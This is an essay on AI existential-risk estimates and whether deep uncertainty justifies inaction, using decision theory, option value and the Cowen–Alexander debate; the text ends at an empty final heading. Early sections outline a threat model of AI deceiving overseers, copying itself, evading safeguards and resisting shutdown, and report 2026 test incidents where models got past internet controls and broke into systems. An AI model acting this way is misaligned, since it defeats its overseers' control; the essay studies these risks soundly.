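# Expert surveys on AI risk and the argument that uncertain risks need no action

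## The claim that uncertain risks need no action

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Many AI researchers give that outcome a small but real probability, and a few think it more likely than not. Nobody can measure the probability the way an insurer measures the risk of fire. Some people conclude that since nobody knows how large the risk is, nobody needs to act on it now. A neutral name for this inference is the *argument from uncertainty*. In a 2023 exchange with the economist Tyler Cowen, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticized a closely related inference, from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine", which he named the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

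### The basic case for the risk

Developers train AI models on data and feedback instead of writing out their goals, so a capable system may come to pursue something its makers never intended. Preventing that is the problem of *alignment*, which Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, describes as matching a model's behaviour and apparent objectives to what humans want. An unintended goal could cause trouble without being malicious because, whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and controlling more money, computers and influence. In practice, such a system might deceive its overseers, copy itself, evade safeguards and resist shutdown, all behaviours listed in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If it were more capable than the people trying to stop it, they might not get a second attempt,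 whereas aviation engineers can learn from each crash. Critics dispute every step of this argument. They say that training may produce goals close enough to the intended ones, that a clever system may still lack the power to do much in the physical world, and that people may spot the trouble while they can still fix it.

In July 2026 OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. The same month Anthropic, a rival lab, disclosed three break-ins by its own Claude models. It first attributed them mainly to operational failures, because staff had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. After finding a fourth, it gave more weight to the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Hall found security specialists who interpreted the break-ins differently from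 the worried AI researchers. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits calls them security incidents and thinks better security practice is the more attainable place to start, though he admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work. The break-ins show that models will cross a boundary when nobody asked them to, but they are weak evidence on whether a model would resist being switched off.

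### Warnings and replies up to late 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement gives no probability, deadline or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could still sign it.

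On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger was referring to future systems, and considers the risk from existing models low, as Maxwell (2026) notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Hinton told the BBC the next day that 10% was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The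 AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which also collected posts from other lab researchers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a long-standing alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

By then people were already arguing about slowing down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not think any company would slow down alone while its competitors continued. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off.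 Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that some chief executives joined the calls for a slowdown in September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had taken the other side, and Semafor quotes him as objecting that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions".

### What a stated probability means

Hubinger's figure is an example of *p(doom)*, a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Such a number means little without the exact event and the deadline, and people often leave out one or both. The table below gives Alexander's own figure as cited by a critic, the psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

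| Person | Event | Deadline | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% | Nolan |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | None reported | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% | Axios |
| Scott Alexander | AI extinguishes humanity | None reported | 20–33% | Pinker |

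Amodei's 25% could cover many outcomes that leave most people alive, so it does not show that he is more worried about extinction than Hinton. Deadlines also change when people repeat forecasts. The data journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half. The number may not be an ordinary estimate either. Axios suggests that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If so, some people who say "10%" mean much the same thing as some who say "nobody knows".

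Surveys add another complication, because someone has to summarize many answers as one number. The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are ranked; the *mean* is their sum divided by their number. Suppose nine people answer 1% and a tenth answers 91%. The median is 1% and the mean is 10%, and a headline could truthfully report either. Answers about AI risk are similarly lopsided, with individual figures ranging from nearly zero to nearly certain, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) shows. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calls means misleading where the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. That seems right for describing what a typical respondent thinks, but less clearly right for deciding what to do. The median would be 1% whether the tenth person answered 5% or 91%, so someone who suspects that the tenth person may be right will want an average that reflects the size of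 that answer.

### Why expert opinion matters, and whose

An AI catastrophe on the scale at issue has never happened, so its probability cannot be calculated from past records, as the odds of dying in a plane crash can. Estimates therefore depend unusually heavily on expert opinion, which critics think is too unreliable for this purpose. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that the public hears "10%" from an alignment lead and takes it for an expert estimate, when no established field has a track record of predicting such an event.

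It is not obvious who the experts on AI risk would be. People who train models know what those models can do this year, but a forecast also depends on how companies, governments and armies would behave, and on how a system far beyond today's would act. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) applies this distinction to Coxon, who he says can testify to what people at the labs believe but makes some other claims that lie outside his expertise. Specialists in AI safety have studied the arguments most closely, but people often enter that field because the arguments already worried them. A 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least concerned. Not knowing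 the concepts may make researchers less concerned, or researchers who are already concerned may be more likely to learn them.

A third kind of candidate is the *superforecaster*, someone with a top record on short-term questions in past forecasting tournaments. Unlike most AI researchers, superforecasters have a record that others can check. But skill at short-term questions may or may not carry over to forecasts about the year 2100.

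### The premise that the argument leaves out

With all this in view, the attraction of the argument from uncertainty is easy to see. The numbers vary wildly, their meanings differ, and the people who supply them have no record of getting such things right. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Therefore, nobody needs to act on that risk now.

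The conclusion does not follow, because ignorance alone does not favour any course of action, including carrying on as before. Getting from 1 to 2 requires a premise such as "when nobody knows how likely a harm is, people should do nothing about it until they find out." Few people would accept that as a general rule. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would not be reassured if they were told instead that nobody at Boeing had any idea of the odds.

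Aryeh Englander raised the same difficulty in a reader comment on AI Snake Oil, asking how a critic can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, or that they would increase the risk, if forecasts of AI risk are unreliable. Englander added that a policy of restricting AI does not follow from unreliable forecasts either.

To be defensible, the missing premise would have to account for the burden a precaution imposes. Every precaution has an *action threshold*, the probability of harm above which it is worth taking. The threshold may be tiny for a precaution that imposes little burden, but it would be far higher for a worldwide halt to AI development. Not knowing the probability of harm does not justify inaction by itself. There must also be some reason to think that the probability is below the threshold for the particular precaution being considered.

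### Five claims in the same words

The argument is hard to answer partly because "it's too uncertain" can mean at least five different things, and a reply to one often doesn't address the others.

| Claim | How someone might put it | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The probability is low | "A machine takeover is a fantasy." | Evidence and arguments about AI |
| The probability is unknown | "I have no idea how likely it is." | Research, and a rule for acting in the meantime |
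| The probability cannot be known | "No data could ever give you that number." | Whether probabilities make sense for unprecedented events |
| More evidence will come in time | "We'll see smaller disasters first, and can respond then." | How early warnings arrive, and how long a response takes |
| The proposed action may do harm | "A pause would hand the lead to someone worse." | The costs and side effects of a given policy |

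Anyone who calls the probability low is claiming to know something about it. Marcus tells his newsletter readers not to worry about human extinction by 2030, and Pinker has expressed scepticism about AI doomsday scenarios since 2018. Either may be right, but a confident low estimate needs support just as a high one does, and it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that all such estimates are guesswork.

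Uncertainty about a risk can be a reason to act. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) accepts that the risk is uncertain but rejects the conclusion that it needs no action. He writes that he does not know how worried he ought to be and, given the stakes, takes that as a reason for as many people as possible to think hard about the question. He also agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He relays the calculation behind it: if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. A sceptic can fairly answer that nobody knows whether mathematicians could achieve even that reduction.

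The academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the stronger claim that the probability *cannot* be known, which they make in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Shendruk, who draws on them, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that pooling many baseless numbers only yields one baseless number. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to stop relying on the probabilities and look for an approach that allows for unknown unknowns, which is a narrower conclusion than that governments should do nothing. They also observe that governments must set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasion. But that comparison relies on the claim that the probability is low. Governments ignore aliens because nobody sees any sign of them, whereas several companies say they are trying to build superintelligence.

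Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, which weakens the case for waiting for more evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts contributed to (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), describes this timing problem as an "evidence dilemma". As Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* summarises it, governments that act too slowly may expose citizens to harm, and those that act without a sound technical understanding risk designing their measures badly. Waiting makes sense when the warning comes early enough to respond. Coxon fears AI that improves itself, which could leave much less time to do so.

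The remaining worry, that action may do harm, does not depend on a low p(doom). Fortune (2026) reported in January that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed the July statement in favour of pacing but also cautioned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". The same worry can even lead a lab that fears the risks to continue its work. Nolan relays Coxon's account that Anthropic's staff understand the danger well but keep racing because they believe no rival would be as responsible.

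## Decision theory: when uncertainty justifies waiting

### The action threshold

How likely a harm must be before a precaution is worth taking depends on the precaution's cost and how much of the risk it removes. A simple way to weigh these comes from *decision theory*, the study of how to choose between options with uncertain results. The size of a loss is multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing $100 counts as an *expected loss* of $10.

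Let p be the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss if it happens. A precaution costs C and removes a share e of the risk. (With e at 0.25, a 10% risk would fall to 7.5%.) The precaution lowers the expected loss by p × e × L, so it is worth taking if that amount is greater than C. Rearranging for p gives the action threshold:

p > C / (e × L)

Suppose a precaution costs 1% as much as the catastrophe would and removes a quarter of the risk. The precaution is then worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%.

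Now take two people who both think the risk is either 0.1% or 20%, depending on which experts are right. The first gives the two views even odds, so her average is 10.05% and she should take the precaution. The second gives the 20% view only one chance in ten, so his average is 2.09% and he should not. Both could truthfully say that they have no idea whether the risk is negligible or enormous, so being that uncertain doesn't settle whether to act. The decision depends on the probability they give the 20% view, and the threshold for this precaution is just under one in five.

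If the precaution cost half as much, the threshold would be 2%, just below the second person's mean. He should then take the precaution, even though his median is 0.1% and he still thinks the risk is probably tiny.

The formula can go wrong if the precaution works worst where people need it most. A safety standard, for example, might work well on fairly safe systems but hardly at all on dangerous ones. Suppose it removes 45% of the risk if the 0.1% view is right, but only 5% if the 20% view is right. The average reduction across the two views is still 25%, and the first person's mean risk is still 10.05%, well above the threshold. But the expected saving is only about 0.5% of L, half of what the precaution costs, so she should not take it.

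Precautions can also do harm. If a halt to AI development caused an expected harm of 0.5% of L by handing the lead to a reckless rival, adding that harm to the cost would raise the threshold from 4% to 6%. The size of L is disputed too. Counting all the generations that extinction would prevent gives a far larger L than counting only people alive today, and a large enough L would justify almost any precaution under the formula. The formula also needs a value for p, even if it is only an average of competing guesses, though some decision rules do without one.

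### What waiting is worth

The threshold applies to a choice between acting now and never acting. Usually people can also delay the decision and learn something in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), two papers on the environment, worked out the value of being able to wait and learn.

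Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. A planner can develop a piece of land now, develop it later, or leave it alone. Development is irreversible, and by the later period the planner will know what each use of the land is worth. As an example, suppose that in the later period the development will be worth 10, and the untouched land will be worth either 0 or 16 with even odds. Development has the higher average value, 10 compared with 8. But a planner who waits can pick the better use once its value is known, and so gets either 10 or 16, an average of 13. Developing now gives up the extra 3, so it makes sense only if it earns more than 3 in the first period.

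Economists call that 3 the *option value*, or *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It equals the average payoff from choosing after the uncertainty is resolved, minus the best average payoff from choosing before, and it can never be negative. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner does not dislike risk itself.

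This is the most respectable argument for waiting, but as Fisher stresses, the option to postpone has value only if the decision maker learns by waiting. So anyone who says that the probability of an AI catastrophe can never be known cannot also defend delay on the grounds that the probability will become clearer. They would have to expect to learn something else, such as which precautions work.

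The argument could also favour either side, depending on which step is irreversible. If building superintelligence is irreversible, AI companies are in the position of the land developer, and option value is a reason for them to wait. If the precaution is irreversible, because a halt might wreck an industry or lose a lead for good, option value is a reason to delay the halt. Environmental economists faced the same problem. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* weighs the sunk costs of a regulation against the "sunk benefits" of the damage it avoids. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies the tension between emitting less today, in case the damage is permanent, and investing less in pollution control, in case the equipment turns out to be a waste.

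Under a policy of "wait and see", the activity that creates the risk continues. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) point out in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* that carrying on with business as usual is a decision to add more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere. Likewise, a government that waits to act on AI is letting companies train stronger models.

According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for keeping options open holds when more flexibility makes information more valuable, but it fails when people are very reluctant to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

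### Whether the warning comes in time

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 and has a 10% chance of happening if nobody does anything. A precaution that removes the whole risk costs 4 now, or 6 later because people will have to do it in a hurry. If the danger is real, a decisive warning arrives in time with probability q. If it is not real, no warning comes and nobody spends anything.

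Acting now costs 4. Waiting costs 6 if the danger is real and the warning comes, and 100 if the danger is real and it doesn't. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.6q + 10(1 − q), which is less than 4 only if q is above about 64%. A person who is confident of a timely warning should wait, even while accepting a 10% risk that is well above the now-or-never threshold of 4%. The required confidence climbs quickly with the risk:

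| Risk of catastrophe | Chance of a timely warning above which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 20% | 85% |
| 50% | 98% |

With these costs, two people who both put the risk at 10% can still disagree about acting now, because one expects a warning and the other does not. They would make much more progress by discussing q than by arguing over whether the risk is 8% or 12%.

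For AI, a timely warning requires three things. Dangerous tendencies have to appear in systems too weak to do lasting damage, people have to notice them and believe what they see, and people have to respond before much stronger systems arrive. If each step had an independent 85% chance of happening, q would be 61%, just below the level that would justify waiting.

The break-ins of July 2026 are some evidence for the first step, since models crossed boundaries in a way that people could detect and survive. They give less support to the second, because Anthropic at first attributed its own cases mainly to operational failures, and a warning that informed people can read in two ways is not decisive. If a later system could deceive its overseers, the absence of alarming evidence would be hard to interpret.

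*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) describes a similar difficulty with global warming. The climate takes centuries to respond fully to the gases already in the air, so much of the warming may be unavoidable by the time the evidence is clear. Its slow pace therefore leaves less time to learn and correct course than one might expect. Runaway AI would probably have the opposite problem, because its effects would follow so quickly that there would be very little time to learn anything.

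Warnings can also be false, which makes waiting less worthwhile. If harmless systems trigger a warning 10% of the time, the required q rises from 64% to 70%. If they do so half the time, the required q rises to 93%.

A third option, besides acting fully and doing nothing, is to pay for a better warning. Suppose q is 50%, so that waiting has an expected cost of 5.3. Spending 1 on monitoring and emergency plans raises q to 80% and lowers the total to about 3.5, which is also less than the 4 that the full precaution costs. The employees who asked in July 2026 for tools to pace AI development wanted something like this, since such tools would make a late response faster and more likely to work. Weitzman similarly wanted climate research into how bad the extremes could be, and tests of emergency measures before anyone needs them. So the argument from option value, where it works at all, will often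 support spending some money now.

### When wider uncertainty raises expected harm

The discussion so far covers catastrophes that either happen or do not. But many harms come in degrees, and uncertainty about the degree can itself raise the expected harm.

Suppose damage equals x², where x is the size of its cause. If x is certain to be 3, the damage is 9. If x has an even chance of being 1 or 5, it still averages 3, but the damage is either 1 or 25, which averages 13. The average is higher because an x of 5 adds 16 to the damage, while an x of 1 lowers it by only 8. A curve that gets steeper like this is *convex*, and by *Jensen's inequality*, uncertainty about x raises the average damage on any such curve if the mean of x stays the same. For x², the average damage is the square of the mean plus the *variance*, a measure of spread, which is 9 + 4 in this example.

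Lewandowsky and colleagues applied this to *climate sensitivity*, the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They drew 10,000 simulated values with a mean of 3°C and assumed that damage rises with the square of the warming. When they widened the standard deviation from 0.5°C to 2.5°C, average damage rose from 9.27 to 14.83 in arbitrary units. The chance of more than 5°C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. The chance of less than 2°C, which people often treat as fairly safe, also rose, from about 1% to more than 42%. Greater uncertainty made a mild outcome much more likely but still increased the expected damage, so a good chance of a mild outcome is not enough reason to relax.

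Their example of sea defences holds even without a convex damage curve. If planners are certain the sea will rise by half a metre, they must raise the dikes by half a metre to keep the flood risk unchanged. If they expect the same rise but with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, a current estimate at the time, they must raise the dikes by about a metre. In a companion paper, Lewandowsky and colleagues also found that the greater the uncertainty, the more likely it is that efforts to stay within a limit such as 2°C will fail.

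They conclude that any appeal to uncertainty is a reason for more concern about unchecked warming. That seems right for climate, given their assumptions, but it is easy to apply the conclusion to AI without those assumptions. The simulations keep the mean fixed while the spread widens, and people who say they don't know how dangerous AI is usually don't know the mean either. If x goes from 3 for certain to an even chance of 0 or 3, uncertainty has grown but average damage has halved, from 9 to 4.5.

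Damage must also keep getting steeper, but extinction puts a ceiling on it, at least for anyone who counts only existing lives. If damage in the first example is capped at 10, a certain value of 3 still gives damage of 9, but an even chance of 1 or 5 gives an average of only 5.5, so the spread lowers the expected harm.

Uncertainty about the probability of a single fixed loss does not change the expected loss if the average probability stays the same, because expected loss rises in proportion to probability. The woman who gives even odds to 0.1% and 20% faces the same expected loss as someone who is sure that the risk is 10.05%. Lewandowsky and colleagues show that more disagreement among experts makes it more likely that the true chance of crossing a temperature threshold is high. But they hold the average chance constant, so the expected harm from an all-or-nothing loss would not change.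 Convexity is therefore a better argument about partial AI disasters than about extinction. If an attack that disables ten hospitals does more than ten times the harm of an attack that disables one, because patients have nowhere else to go, then uncertainty about how far attacks could spread is a reason to prepare for more than the average case.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman went much further in his 2009 paper. Under what he called the *dismal theorem*, the mere possibility of unlimited disaster can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit calculation.

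The theorem is about *fat tails*. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme outcomes become improbable so quickly that an analyst can soon ignore them. In a fat-tailed distribution, their probability falls more slowly, so even the most extreme outcomes may matter. Weitzman argues that fat tails arise from ignorance. Suppose future living standards follow a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide it is. People have to estimate its width from limited observations, which will include few or no disasters, so they cannot rule out a very wide curve. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a new curve with fat tails.

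He then asks how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. The worse off people turn out to be, the more that unit would be worth to them. As disasters get larger, its value grows exponentially, while their probability shrinks only as a power of their size. For example, if the value doubles with every step in size and the probability falls with the fourth power, the value times the probability is about 0.1 at size 10, 6.6 at size 20 and 430,000 at size 40. The total across all sizes therefore has no limit. More observations make the probability fall faster, but no finite number of them makes it fall fast enough to keep the total finite.

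Because an infinite answer is useless, Weitzman sets a floor under consumption and ties its level to the value society places on its own survival. The theorem is that as the value placed on survival rises without limit, so does the value of the guaranteed unit, however much data people have. In one of his examples, survival is worth 1,000 times current consumption and a life-ending catastrophe has a probability of 0.5%. People would then give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. With 100 instead of 1,000, which is closer to the usual estimates for a single human life, the same equations give 33%. Nobody knows the right number for a civilisation, and Weitzman complains that conventional studies hide how much depends on it.

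Weitzman argued that the burden of proof lies with analysts who leave the worst cases out, and that setting small, vague probabilities to zero is not a neutral simplification. He did not think that people should spend everything they have on the climate. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities.

William Nordhaus, an economist who had long modeled climate policy, thought the theorem's assumptions too strong. His draft paper *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) shows that fat tails are not enough to produce the result. The tails have to be very fat or people's aversion to risk very high, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Strangely, that last assumption implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer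 asteroid whether the chance of impact is one in a hundred or one in a number written as 1 followed by a million zeros. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

Nordhaus also argues that physical evidence limits how bad things can get. He uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to cap climate sensitivity at around 12°C, which is alarming but finite. He also examines falls in output per head across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and finds that severe economic disasters are common but that their tail is too thin for the theorem to apply. The economic evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tail was noticeably fatter for falls of more than 70%, and all of these were disasters in single countries that could trade with and get aid from the rest of the world. They therefore provide little evidence about a disaster that affects every country.

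His most useful objection for AI policy is that the theorem leaves out the effect of policy. An infinite expected loss is no reason to buy a precaution that does nothing to reduce it. If no technology could stop the worst asteroids, for example, the fatness of their tail would be irrelevant to the choice. In terms of the action threshold, even an enormous L cannot justify a precaution when e is zero. When e is above zero, an unlimited L lowers the threshold to zero, so every precaution with the slightest chance of helping passes, including precautions that contradict each other. One person could demand a halt to AI because it might kill everyone, and another could demand faster progress because AI might stop a pandemic that would kill everyone. Weitzman saw this difficulty himself and asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power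 and geoengineering. He admitted that he did not have the full answer.

Both economists mention something like an AI catastrophe. Weitzman includes "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen nightmare scenarios, and Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement" next to asteroids. Weitzman felt that none of the other scenarios was nearly as critical as climate change, but conceded that this was perhaps little more than intuition. His reasons for worrying less about some of them do not obviously apply to AI. He worries less about asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions, and less about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tried vast numbers of mutations, which gives some reason to think the modified plants will not overrun the wild ones. AI has no comparable record of past cases, and there is no accepted theory of how much damage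 it could do at most.

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concludes that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. The philosopher Dethier thinks the two men disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in political decisions. That question is hard when the chance is one in a million. It is less pressing for anyone who accepts a figure like Hubinger's or Hinton's, because at 10% an ordinary calculation of expected loss justifies many precautions even without the tails.

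## The strongest defences of inaction under deep uncertainty, and the replies

Some people refuse to put a probability on an AI catastrophe and still conclude that development should go ahead. Tyler Cowen is the best known of them, and his argument is better than the label "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" suggests.

### The 2023 exchange

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) expects AI to end a period in which the United States dominated the world and technology did not change radically, the only conditions most living Americans have known. He argues that people can forecast the near-term effects of a radical technology, imperfectly, but not the long-term ones. His example is the printing press, which brought both the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, though nobody at the start had any real idea what it would bring. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism"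 about AI, and considers extinction possible but fairly unlikely, like every other specific scenario.

Cowen also distrusts how people come to worry. Destroying is easier than creating, so someone who thinks about the future from a blank slate can easily imagine everything ending but struggles to imagine how a society would work. He thinks such people become more pessimistic the longer they argue, and mistake their pessimism for foresight.

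Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the old calm is ending anyway and a society that turned AI down would still face upheaval, perhaps with nothing in return. He thinks AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American dominance, whereas waiting might mean a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He sees no prospect of an international agreement. He supports alignment research and has funded some of it, but opposes slowing down. According to the episode description in his *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state.

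Cowen is comparing two dangerous courses, which is hard to do without probabilities. Suppose AI would remove every other existential risk, and that those risks add up to 2%. Building AI then improves the odds of survival only if AI itself adds less than 2%, and someone who is radically agnostic about AI cannot say whether it does. Cowen also makes his own long-term forecast that the good from this technological change will considerably outweigh the bad. He may be right, but he needs a reason to exempt that forecast from his agnosticism.

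In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander quotes Cowen on unpredictability and distant possibilities, and looks for a version of the argument that works. He suggests Cowen may mean that inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the base rate is very low. Alexander replies that the base rate depends on what one counts. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have left humanity alive, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. That count simplifies human evolution, since some older species evolved into the newer ones and modern humans interbred with Neanderthals. But Alexander doesn't rely on the 100%, because he only needs to show that choosing a base rate takes an argument, which Cowen had not given.

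Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is just one of many possible outcomes. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries, they might want to buy uranium, or they might be long dead. If someone lists a hundred possibilities, one of which is that the aliens kill all humans, and treats them as equally likely, the chance of extinction is 1%. Adding more possibilities to the list would lower that figure without making the ship any safer.

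A last possibility is that people should treat anything unproven as impossible. Alexander compares this with doctors who, early in the coronavirus outbreak, found no studies of whether the virus spread between humans and told people to relax.

His own rule is that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50%, and that any other figure needs a specific argument. This has the same defect as counting scenarios. Someone who knows only that a ball is red, blue or green cannot give each colour 50%. He is more convincing when he says that anyone who calls a risk distant needs a reason beyond ignorance. But he barely discusses the claims about China and the end of stasis, so his label fits only part of Cowen's post.

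Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who agrees with Cowen about almost every other technology, answered the rest. He denies that his worry depends on a specific scenario. If something smarter and faster than people can copy itself and is pursuing a goal, he expects it to gain control of the future by one route or another, and he thinks most of the resulting worlds would be worthless by human standards. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the moves. The comparison holds only if advanced AI would be something like an opponent, which critics of the basic case deny. General remarks about the unpredictability of technology do little to settle that disagreement, which is specifically about AI.

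In reply to the plane analogy, Mowshowitz says that if everyone has to board one eventually, he would work on aircraft safety first. On China, he imagines, without endorsing the numbers, that building advanced AI quickly in America carries a 50% chance that everyone dies and that letting China build it carries a 75% chance. If those numbers were right, racing might be the least bad choice, but it would be wrong to call the 50% undefined and then treat it as almost zero. Cowen's argument could justify taking a large risk of extinction, but it cannot show that the risk is small.

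### Decision rules that use a range of probabilities

Economists call deep uncertainty *Knightian*, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from measurable risk. On some views, nobody can express it as a single probability. But people can still reason with a range of probabilities.

Suppose the most anyone can say is that the risk of catastrophe lies between 0.1% and 20%, and nobody is willing to call one part of the range more likely than another. The precaution on offer is the earlier one with an action threshold of 4%, which costs 1% as much as the catastrophe would and removes a quarter of the risk. If the catastrophe is a loss of 100, the expected losses are:

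| Probability of catastrophe | Without the precaution | With the precaution, including its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.075 |
| 4% | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 |

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out the theory of a worst-case rule called *maxmin expected utility*. People who follow it judge each option by the probability in the range that makes it look worst. Here that probability is 20% for both options. The loss is then 16 with the precaution and 20 without it, so they take the precaution.

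The rule gives great weight to the highest estimate. Raising the bottom of the range from 0.1% to 19% would not affect its recommendation, but a single alarmist could change it by raising the top, unless others had grounds for excluding that estimate. The rule also does not always favour caution. If the precaution might also help a reckless rival, adding an expected loss of 0 to 5, its worst case rises to 21, which is worse than the worst case of doing nothing.

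Truman Bewley, another economist, proposed a different rule in 1986. On his account, people should leave the status quo only for an option that is better under every probability in the range. The precaution fails this test, because at a probability of 0.1% it costs 1 and saves only 0.025. It would pass only if the bottom of the range were above 4%. This is probably the most rigorous defence of inaction. It doesn't require anyone to believe the risk is low, or to confuse not knowing with being safe.

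But this defence depends on what counts as the status quo. If the law already required the precaution, the same rule would keep it, because at a probability of 20%, dropping it would save 1 but add 5 to the expected loss. Two countries with identical beliefs and costs could follow opposite policies indefinitely because one had already passed a law requiring the precaution and the other had not.

With AI, it isn't clear which option is the status quo. If it is the absence of regulation, Bewley's rule protects the companies. If it is the set of AI systems that exist today, a company that wants to train a much stronger one has to show that doing so is better than not doing so under every probability of catastrophe in the range. At 20%, the benefits would have to be worth more than a fifth of the loss from a catastrophe. A company might reply that training stronger models is its status quo, because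 it has done so every year for a long time. But each stronger model is a new departure, so it is odd to defend the practice with a rule that favours staying put.

Cowen cannot use Bewley's rule either, because he insists that there is no stasis to preserve. If he is right, there is no safe default when the probabilities give no clear answer.

Both rules support some precautions. Even if the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1%, a precaution that removes a quarter of the risk is worth taking if it costs less than 0.025% of what the catastrophe would cost and does no harm of its own. The range of estimates therefore leaves room to dispute expensive measures, but not sufficiently cheap ones.

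### Whether a government can act on a guess

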